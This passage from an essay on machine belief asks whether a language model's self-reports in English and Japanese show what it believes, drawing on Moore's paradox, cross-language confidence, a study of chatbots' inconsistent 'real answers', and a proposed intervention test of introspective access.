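### Asking the model what it believes

One could also ask the model what it believes. G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. It would also be absurd for a model to say in English that Tom knows how to ski but that it doesn't believe he does. But a model could answer "はい" ("yes") to the Japanese question and then say in English that it doesn't believe Tom knows how to ski without absurdity, provided that the Japanese and English phrases differ in meaning.

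So if a model says in English that it doesn't believe Tom knows how to ski, and says in Japanese that it does, this adds little to its original answers, because the new questions also contain the disputed phrase. A better question would avoid that phrase, such as whether the model believes Tom could get down a beginners' slope without falling. Different answers to this question would be better evidence of a conflict in belief, or of an error in one language.

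If a model's stated confidence in an answer is 95% in English and 55% in Japanese, it may really be less certain in Japanese, or it may have learned from its training text that writers in one language hedge more than writers in the other. Researchers could compare the stated figures with how often the model changes its answer over repeated trials in each language.

Mizumoto and colleagues told the chatbots that their answers were contradictory and asked for their "real answer", which is close to asking for a self-report. They called a chatbot steadfast if it denied the inconsistency, and meta-inconsistent if it corrected itself differently in different chats. ChatGPT and Claude were meta-inconsistent even when the conflict was between two answers to the same question. This suggests that the "real answer" a chatbot gives is not a reliable guide to what it believes.

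They also note that research on introspection in language models mostly tests whether a model can use its own outputs, not whether it has direct access to its internal representations. A model could describe its beliefs about Tom by rereading what it has just written, as a stranger could. To test for direct access, researchers could change the state that represents Tom's ability without changing the text, then ask in both languages whether the model believes that he can ski. If its report changed in English but not in Japanese, only the English report would depend on that state and provide any evidence of what it contains.
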